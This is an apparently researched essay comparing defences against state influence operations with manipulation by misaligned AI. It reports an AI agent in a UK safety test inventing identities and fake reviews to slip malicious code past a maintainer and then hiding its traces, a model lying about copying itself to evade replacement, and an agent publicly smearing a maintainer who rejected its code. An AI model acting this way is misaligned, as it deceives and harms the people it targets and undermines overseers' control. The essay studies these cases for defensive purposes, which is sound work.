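# Epistemic safeguards against foreign influence operations and against manipulation by AI systems

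## Influence operations, misaligned AI and the four kinds of safeguard

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what people in a target society believe or do. States have run many of the best-documented ones against rival countries. Over the past decade, democracies have built up defences against such operations: technical records of where a photograph or video came from, staff at online platforms who remove fake accounts, lessons in how propaganda works, and public bodies that hear evidence before they decide. These defences are mostly based on the assumption that the attacker is a foreign government with human staff, a budget and an interest in staying hidden. A newer possible attacker is an AI system that persuades or deceives people for ends nobody gave it. Whether each defence would be effective against such a system depends on how the defence works and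 which assumptions about the attacker it relies on.

### Two kinds of attacker

In a recent state-linked campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), operators who were very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts for the "International Burke Institute". This supposed expert community gave a street address in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles that the site credited to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

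That campaign was misuse, because people chose its aim and the chatbot wrote what they asked for. A misaligned AI, in the sense used here, pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, applies the word more broadly, to a system that tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. On the widest reading, that would include a chatbot that faithfully wrote Russian propaganda, since most of society would object, so the narrower sense is more useful here.

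This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward may not accurately reflect what they want. In one experiment the report cites, human feedback unintentionally made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

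### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, defines the main terms. Persuasion is the broad term for attempts to shape someone's beliefs or actions that the person can, at least in theory, resist, unlike coercion. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is manipulation that deliberately plants a false belief. Someone can manipulate without deceiving, for instance by playing on another person's emotions to get a favour.

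The two forms of persuasion are harder to tell apart in a conversation than in theory, because a speaker may use both. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome, a distinction that matters more for judging defences. On this account, manipulation always does process harm because it tries to get around a person's reasoning, which is wrong even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The researchers measured the two separately in a study of 10,101 people, counting manipulative cues for process harm and changes in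 belief and behaviour for outcome harm. The European Union's AI Act applies an outcome test, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Most defences against influence operations check the process, such as whether an account belongs to its claimed owner or whether a video shows what its caption says. But an honest argument can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded, on good nutritional grounds, to give a child a meal that contains an allergen nobody mentioned. An AI system that argued openly and with true statements could likewise lead people to harm and still pass every process check. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so it would at least exclude true arguments that serve a hidden aim. But a hidden aim may not be detectable from the text, and a reader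 who checks every fact may find nothing wrong.

### Four steps, four safeguards

*AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), breaks campaigns into stages. Operators study the audience, set up personas and accounts, and produce a steady flow of content. Bots and platform algorithms amplify it, operators argue with real users, and in the final stage people change their minds or act. Four steps are enough for considering what could stop a campaign: operators make content, spread it, get people to believe it, and thereby change a decision. The Burke Institute made its index and posts, spread them over at least five platforms, and used famous names to make them credible. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it changed a decision.

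Democracies began most of their present work on countering foreign influence operations after the 2016 US presidential election, during which the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian company, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The operation's measurable effect seems to have been small. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) recounts that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content on the platform, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to sow doubt and distrust, so changed votes are an incomplete measure of what it achieved. Democracies built their defences because they had discovered such an operation, although nobody had shown that it worked.

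Content provenance is a verifiable record of who or what made a piece of media and how it was edited. The main open standard, Content Credentials, attaches cryptographically signed statements to a media file. It comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that identifies it as AI-generated. Both safeguards act on the first step, making content. They can make it harder to pass off a forgery as genuine, but they cannot prevent someone from making one.

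Platform integrity teams find and remove fake accounts and covert campaigns. In 2018 Facebook popularised the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. The rule is about conduct, so even a true post breaks it if it comes from a fake persona, an invented identity that makes one actor look like an independent person. These teams work on the second step, spreading. AI companies now employ investigators who do similar work, which is how the Burke accounts were found.

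Media literacy means teaching people to judge sources and recognise tricks. Some schools taught it long before the 2016 election added foreign disinformation to its subjects. One branch, prebunking (also called inoculation), shows people a manipulation technique before they encounter it in real use. Media literacy targets the third step, being believed, and the usual measure of success is discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. CSET described discerning people as the "ultimate line of defense" against automated disinformation.

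Deliberative institutions are bodies whose members hear evidence and argue under set rules before they decide, such as juries, parliamentary committees and citizens' assemblies. Of the four kinds of safeguard, they are the least connected to the events of 2016, since most of the forms are far older than social media and their designers were not thinking about foreign propaganda. They protect the last step, the decision, by giving members a chance to contest one another's false beliefs before anyone votes. CSET's December 2021 recommendations included provenance standards, shared detection across platforms and public education, but not deliberative institutions.

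### Scale, targeting and motive

State operations and a misaligned AI could differ in many ways, but three matter most for these defences.

Scale is the number of people an attacker can reach and the cost of reaching them. Campaigns run by people are expensive. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a Chinese law-enforcement effort to suppress dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to lower that cost. A swarm consists of many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human oversight, so one adversary could run thousands of personas. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that distributing content often costs more than producing it, and that only about 1% of the content platforms flag as misleading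 is classified as AI-generated. Operators also still need older tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and seldom stay on one platform. Distribution costs would matter less for an AI system that already has an audience. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to the safety report.

Influence operations and misaligned AI differ in whom they target. A government that wants to swing an election has to persuade many voters. An AI system that needs a password, a permission or more computing power may have to convince only one gatekeeper, a person who must approve an action, such as a code reviewer, an official or an auditor. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier literature, includes the risk that a misaligned system would persuade or deceive people into giving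 it resources or weapons. The safety report reproduces a small laboratory example in which the only target was an imagined manager. Researchers told Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then wrote to it as "management" to ask how a copy of it had ended up on a server meant for its replacement. The model said it was not sure how that could have happened. When asked where the new model had gone, it claimed to be the new model. Because the researchers had supplied the goal, the exchange shows what the model could do under pressure but is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted.

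Motive includes both what an attacker wants and what it could lose. A state may want to reduce support for Ukraine in Germany, but other states can respond by expelling its diplomats, restricting its trade or damaging its reputation. Exposure usually harms the state, although Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome being caught, because news of widespread manipulation also spreads distrust. An AI system might seek access, resources or just a high score on a badly designed measure. Diplomatic penalties would not affect it, but its developer could shut it down or retrain it. A system whose goals depended on continuing to run would therefore have a reason to hide. It is uncertain whether real systems would weigh such consequences consistently.

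### Judging defences without a case to test them on

Nobody has documented a misaligned AI running a mass persuasion campaign of its own. The safety report found rudimentary deceptive behaviour in specific laboratory settings, and only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation of any kind is widespread or effective outside them. The report appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI agents under test attacked the company Hugging Face in July, but that attack was a break-in, so it is not an example of such a campaign.

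With no campaign by a misaligned AI to learn from, we have to judge a defence by its assumptions about the attacker. Removing fake accounts works only if the attacker needs them, and sanctions work only if the attacker has something a government can take away. If a defence's assumptions hold for both states and AI systems, its record against states is a rough guide to how it would perform against AI, but if they hold only for states, even an excellent record offers no reassurance.

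*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts safeguards by the point at which they act. It describes a chain from the development of an AI capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then a wider impact. Developers and regulators can intervene at the first two links by training a model to refuse certain requests or by restricting who gets it. Adaptation takes the capability as given and acts on the other three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more expensive, defence lowers the chance that such use succeeds when it does happen, and remedy limits the damage after it has succeeded. For example, if a criminal sends deceptive emails to steal a company's secrets, the company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train them to spot such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot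 trust what was stolen (remedy).

They apply the scheme to several risks, two of which are closely related to AI persuasion. They offer the measures as illustrations and do not claim that any of them works.

| | Election manipulation with generative AI | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Criminal penalties for interference; proof that account holders are human | Limits on automation in high-stakes decisions |
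| Defence | Public awareness campaigns, content provenance, detection tools | Human approval, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Open investigations; in extreme cases a new election | Removal of harmful AI decision-makers; shared incident reports |

The two columns have no measures in common. The threat in the election column is a human who misuses AI, while in the other it is institutions gradually handing decisions to AI because that seems efficient, which requires no deception. A misaligned AI that persuades people falls between these cases and would call for some measures from each column. Bernardi and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, where they concede that the word "use" is too narrow because loss of control may involve no user.

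Avoidance takes two forms, both borrowed from military strategy. Deterrence by denial makes an action harder to carry out. One example is proof that an account holder is human, which could obstruct an AI system as well as a troll farm. Deterrence by punishment, such as criminal law, imposes a penalty afterwards. It can deter only an attacker that expects the penalty and has reason to avoid it.

Later work, including the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), draws on this scheme to look for indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from AI. Remedies may be the hardest part to apply to manipulation by AI. A country can rerun an election, as Germany and Malawi have done, if someone finds out that the first one went wrong. The equivalent is less obvious after a gatekeeper has given an AI system the access it requested.

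## How a state's campaign and an AI system's own campaign differ

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence operations, one from Russia and the other from Iran. Two months earlier the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people on the internet. An agent is a model connected to tools that can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. People chose the aim in all three cases. In the Russian and Iranian operations they also chose to deceive, but nobody at AISI had told the agents to deceive anyone.

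### A think tank whose staff did not know who ran it

OpenAI called the Russian operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on the region's relations with India, according to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. Under Clark's name, the operators hired local researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote reports for the centre's website. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI as saying that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre and did not merely work for it, because their internal reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing,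 according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of NBC News reporting.

According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. The International Burke Institute, the Russian front that OpenAI had exposed in August, mostly copied other people's work. Anyone can discover the copying by searching for a sentence from a copied article. An honest researcher's own report has no copying to discover, and the researcher will defend it sincerely if asked.

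The operation's most successful campaign, in Peru, also relied on people who acted in good faith. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and written to schools, asking them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. As KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* explains, nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for Ukrainian independence, while many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The news story was broadly true, so a fact-checker who asked only whether the school had held the event would have confirmed it, even though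 a forged email had led to the event.

The operators described similar tricks elsewhere. In Ecuador, by their account, they used another forged address to persuade schools to hold ceremonies of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, adds that OpenAI found matching stories in the Ecuadorian press and a denial from the education ministry. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group spread a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply. The government publicly denied it.

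Much of this evidence comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors, usually with ChatGPT's help, and the operators had reason to exaggerate. According to CNA, they asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. OpenAI matched some claims to news stories, fact-checks and official denials but could not corroborate all of them.

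Some of the doubtful claims are hard to classify. Lautman recounts that the operators took credit for graffiti in Buenos Aires against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and for a fabricated story that he bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Researchers had previously linked both to Politology, a network that grew out of the organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Russian businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. The operators may have been telling the truth if Dark Clark belongs to Politology, but OpenAI could not determine whether it does.

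Calling Dark Clark or the Iranian operation a state's campaign is partly an inference. OpenAI did not name a Russian agency behind Dark Clark, although Lautman cites leaked documents which indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over Politology. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, which it could not identify. The two operations' messages served the interests of the Russian and Iranian governments. This is good evidence that the messages were meant to please those governments, but weaker evidence that the governments ordered them.

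### Why planted articles reached further than fake accounts

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, invented seven supposedly Western journalists. Its operators had ChatGPT edit English drafts to suit particular publications and then write the emails offering them to editors. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's finding of "almost 100 articles published or syndicated" in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was supposedly an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public information about his account showed that it was based in Iran.

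The same operation also wrote social media comments in English and Persian about the war between the United States and Iran. The comments OpenAI found typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many from the operation's own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI put the articles in category four and the comments in category two of its six-point scale for influence operations. This is a better comparison than one between two unrelated campaigns, because the articles and comments came from one operation and covered much the same subject in the same period.

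This is probably because an outlet already has readers, while a new fake account has no followers and strangers have little reason to believe it. An editor who accepts an article gives its author access to the outlet's audience and some of its credibility. Some outlets also promoted the Iranian articles from their own social media accounts. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, made a similar point in a story that Michigan Public (2024) carried about OpenAI's first report of this kind. He said that producing content is the easy part, and that operators struggle to get it in front of people in a credible way.

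But publication did not guarantee readers, and the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media, according to 24 Chasa. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before they appear. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News. The outlet told NPR that it was reviewing its submissions process.

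AI probably helped the Iranians most with their language. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence operations, told NPR that ChatGPT gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. AI was less useful to the Russians, who mainly wanted to save effort on their internal reports, which Linvill thinks helped get them caught. OpenAI, quoted by Fakti, judged that both operations resembled sophisticated campaigns from before generative AI, with AI easing some of the work.

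### What a rating of five measures

OpenAI rated Dark Clark category five, its highest rating for any operation since it began publishing these reports. The rating uses the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020 to measure how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts its operators control.

A category one campaign stays on a single platform, and nobody outside that platform picks up its message. OpenAI gave this rating to a campaign on X whose posts mostly drew little or no engagement. A category two operation may use several platforms but does not spread into authentic communities. None of the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* scored above category two. Category four campaigns reach the traditional media, as both of the October operations did, which OpenAI notes in a passage quoted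 in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. A campaign reaches category five when politicians or other prominent people take up its message. Nimmo reserved category six for campaigns that lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

The rating of five reflects public comments by politicians in several countries. It does not show that anyone in Peru or Poland thought worse of Ukraine afterwards. A denial can also be a sign of success on such a scale, because governments seldom deny rumours that nobody has heard. The scale suits investigators because they can find politicians' comments in the public record, while measuring a change in opinion would require surveys from before and after the campaign.

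A scale that ranks influence operations by how many channels they use and whether they reach the public would be a poor measure of an attack on a gatekeeper. Suppose an AI system used private messages to persuade one official to give it access to a government network. The operation would fall into category one because it used one channel and never reached the public, even though it had fully succeeded.

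### An AI agent that tried to win over a code reviewer

AISI's test was a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. They then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

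AISI's *Incident Report* also gives the number of runs for each of these models, which allows a rough comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are not rates of deception. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

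Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that in the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone may propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to approve it, so the agent had to persuade a person.

The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers and then created several fake identities. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the supposedly independent review. The agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it. It also sent messages and files directly to other people to try to get them to run harmful code. When someone publicly questioned the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier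 activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity.

Russian operators have used fake personas in much the same way for years, usually to make an opinion look popular. Here the agent used them to try to convince a single maintainer that someone else had already done the checking. A busy maintainer has good reason to rely on other reviewers, and the agent tried to exploit this.

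The attempt failed because the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. Separately, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Neither needed to know that an AI system was behind the accounts, since malicious code should be refused whoever submits it. But code is unusually easy to check. An official weighing a request for access, or an editor considering a plausible article, has no equivalent way to test it safely.

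AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI detected the incident late. The alert came from a general check on network traffic because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this lack of monitoring the common failure in a series of recent incidents at AI companies and AISI. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

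### How much the incident shows

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to stay away from real people or to avoid social engineering (manipulating someone into granting access or taking a risky action). In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

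It is harder to tell whether the agent thought the maintainers were real. AISI says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. The technical report, as quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), describes activity directed at "what were, in practice, real people", which leaves open what the agent believed. Its belief made no difference to the maintainer, but it matters a great deal for predicting what such models will do elsewhere. If the agent took the maintainers for characters in an exercise, it may have treated lying to them as part of that exercise, and the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it believes to be real. If it knew they were real and lied anyway, similar behaviour in ordinary use is more likely.

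Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the idea that the agents went rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet a goal as stated but violate its intent. She worries that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident, and she thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm.

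Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried about the agents themselves. Models from several developers have now acted in ways their operators had not authorised, so Hobbhahn argues that a quirk in one company's training is unlikely to be the cause. He says the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent such behaviour and still have not managed to. He also thinks the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

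Mitchell is right that the incident gives no sign of an independent agenda, since the agent was working on the task AISI had set. But AISI had asked it to break into a simulated network, not to lie to a volunteer on the open internet. The campaign was the agent's own only in the sense that the agent was misaligned in its means, while its goal came from people. AISI says this was the first time it had seen deception of this severity aimed at a real person without prompting. Socket notes that AISI considers this the largest difference from the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents had reached real computer systems but had not manipulated people.

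### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 another AI agent put pressure on a gatekeeper, this time in public. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, rejected a change the agent had submitted, because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent looked into his past work and then published a post accusing him by name of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. He did not change his decision.

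The Decoder reports that a human was at least partly behind a "smear campaign" against an open-source developer, which seems to be this case. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having told it to write the post. But the operator had supplied a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down. That makes the case weaker evidence of unprompted behaviour than AISI's, where investigators had the full records of the runs.

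Unlike AISI's case, this one shows an agent applying pressure without hiding that it was an AI or inventing independent reviewers. It tried to punish a refusal by damaging the reputation of the person who had refused. A rule against fake accounts would not obviously have covered this, and the post could have put pressure on him even if everything in it had been true.

### The cases side by side

| | Dark Clark (Russian) | Bogus Bylines (Iranian) | Mythos 5 agent (AISI's test) |
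|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Several Latin American countries; a front organisation with paid staff and more than 60 articles | Seven personas and almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets over 15 months | One software project and a few people over 34.5 hours |
| Targeting | Schools and news outlets, and through them the public | Editors, and through them their readers; also social media users | Maintainers who could approve the code, and others who might run it |
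| Motive | Damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia; the operators also wanted credit from their superiors | Spread messages about the US–Iran war, possibly for a paying client | Solve the challenge that AISI had set |

The AI agent's campaign looks much smaller than the others in the table, but the comparison is not quite fair because the agent ran for only about a day and a half and needed just one approval. The two kinds of campaign are also more alike in their targeting than they first appear. Both had to persuade someone with the authority to give them access to a much larger group. The Iranian operators had to convince an editor before they could reach the publication's readers, and the agent had to convince a maintainer before its code could reach the project's users.

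The cases differ more clearly in motive. The agent had no dispute with the maintainers and was interested in open-source software only for its use in the test, so it had no political aim to bargain over.

### What a million conversations would cost

Dark Clark needed paid researchers and managers, and its operators had to report to someone. An AI system could do much of this work without paying staff.

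If an attacker used human operators to hold a million conversations of 14 minutes each, they would need about 233,000 hours, or about 117 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This somewhat overstates the labour, because an operator can handle other chats while one person is reading or typing. Operators who each handled four chats at once would need about 58,000 hours.

Now suppose an AI system holds the conversations and writes six replies of 294 words in each. That is 1,764 words per conversation, or about 1.76 billion words in total. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the replies would take about 2.35 billion output tokens. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost roughly $24,000, or about ten cents per hour of conversation.

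The model also has to process the earlier conversation before each new reply, and companies charge for this input too. By the end, it has processed its first reply five times, its second four times and so on, for a total of 15 replies. Over a million conversations, that comes to about 5.9 billion input tokens, which would add about $12,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The other person's messages and the model's instructions would add more, but the total would probably stay in the tens of thousands of dollars.

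Finding a million people willing to talk could cost far more than the replies. At a dollar of advertising for each person who started a conversation, recruitment would cost a million dollars, about 40 times as much. The calculation doesn't estimate how many of those people would change their minds, but it shows that the cost of writing no longer limits a campaign much, while the cost of reaching people still does. This fits the Iranian case, where the operators could produce as many comments as they liked but found an audience only by borrowing an existing one.

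If an AI system ran a campaign for its own ends, its operator would pay for the tokens, as AISI did for the agent that tried to deceive the maintainers. An unsanctioned campaign could therefore show up as unexplained spending, but a single 34-hour run would probably be too small for anyone to notice.

### States also target individuals

States have long cultivated individual officials, and AI makes it easier to prepare a personal approach to each of them. Defences against state campaigns therefore can't protect only the public and leave gatekeepers to the defences against AI systems' own campaigns.

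In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. They reported that the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents, known as the GoLaxy files, also describe a system that uses realistic personas to produce propaganda adapted to its target. GoLaxy disputed the researchers' account. The existence of a profile also does not prove that anyone used it, so the files are better evidence of an interest in influencing individuals than of success at it.

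Other Chinese-language accounts seem to have gone further than collecting profiles. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes users who had ChatGPT translate messages that resembled attempts at social engineering. The messages supposedly came from employees of three organisations with an interest in geopolitics. AISI's agent similarly invented identities to win the trust of particular people.

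A state can also direct a mass campaign at one person. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags and memes attacking her appeared on several platforms, and the user later had ChatGPT polish a report on the operation. The attack on Shambaugh was much smaller, but it too used public criticism against one person who had made an unwelcome decision.

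### Why an AI system might want mass opinion

Two early arguments hold that persuasion could give AI systems, or the people who control them, power over society as a whole. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made one of them in his 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*, which argued that AI systems that help their users convince other people might become powerful well before AI could do most other things. In his scenario, which doesn't require any AI system to have a goal of its own, political and ideological groups adopt these tools to win and keep followers. As more groups do so, society becomes worse at reasoning together and might pass a point after which nobody can steer AI development in a safer direction.

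Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, developed the idea in *Risks from AI Persuasion* (2021). An AI system can influence people without being more intelligent than they are, because it can be cheap, always available and adapted to each person. Barnes worried that the assistants and companions people talk to every day could gradually move users towards whatever views the systems' makers or training favoured. She was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of aligning AI, or simply one of the ways the world might change.

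Both arguments hold only if AI persuasion is considerably stronger than what advertisers and political parties can already do, or so widespread that small effects add up. Both also mostly start with people who use the tools for their own purposes. Extending them to a misaligned AI that seeks mass influence requires further assumptions. The system would need an aim that public opinion could advance, and it would have to pursue that aim consistently across a very large number of conversations, any of which its developer might read. Deceiving one gatekeeper requires much less, which may be why the incidents so far involve individuals.

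Mass opinion might still be useful to a system, for instance if it aimed to stay in service. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o had tried to bring this about. But a model with that aim could have encouraged the same attachment through its ordinary conversations, without using fake accounts.

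## How far conversation with AI changes beliefs and actions

Four large sets of experiments published in 2025 and 2026 measured how much a conversation with an AI model changed people's minds or behaviour. Researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford led three, and Google DeepMind ran the fourth on its own model. In every case the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the results are evidence of what such models can do on request, not of whether they would try it unprompted.

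### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a person who argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person.

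A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings, on a 0–100 scale, of the people it talked to and those of the control group. AI models moved people's ratings by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
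| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues for everyone and averaged eight hours of paid research beforehand. The debaters and tournament performers earned more per conversation the closer they came to AI's effect, and the best four persuaders in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, the best individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp. AI also won over a larger share of opponents. Of the people who started out against the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

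Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching. Over about eight hours, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with AI's results in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 pp behind before coaching and 4.1 pp behind after it. (The table has a smaller lead over debaters because it pools AI's results from three experiments.)

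### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero (± 1.7). People talked with the slower AI for as many turns as before, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

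Hackenburg and colleagues think the important difference is the number of factual claims. Unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and constrained AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Participants' ratings of the constrained AI also fit this explanation. They thought its arguments were weaker and felt they learned less from it, but their ratings of its empathy fell only about half as much.

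Making more claims might be more persuasive because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation either. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. They were then as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive than each of the AI's, and the AI made up for this by making many more.

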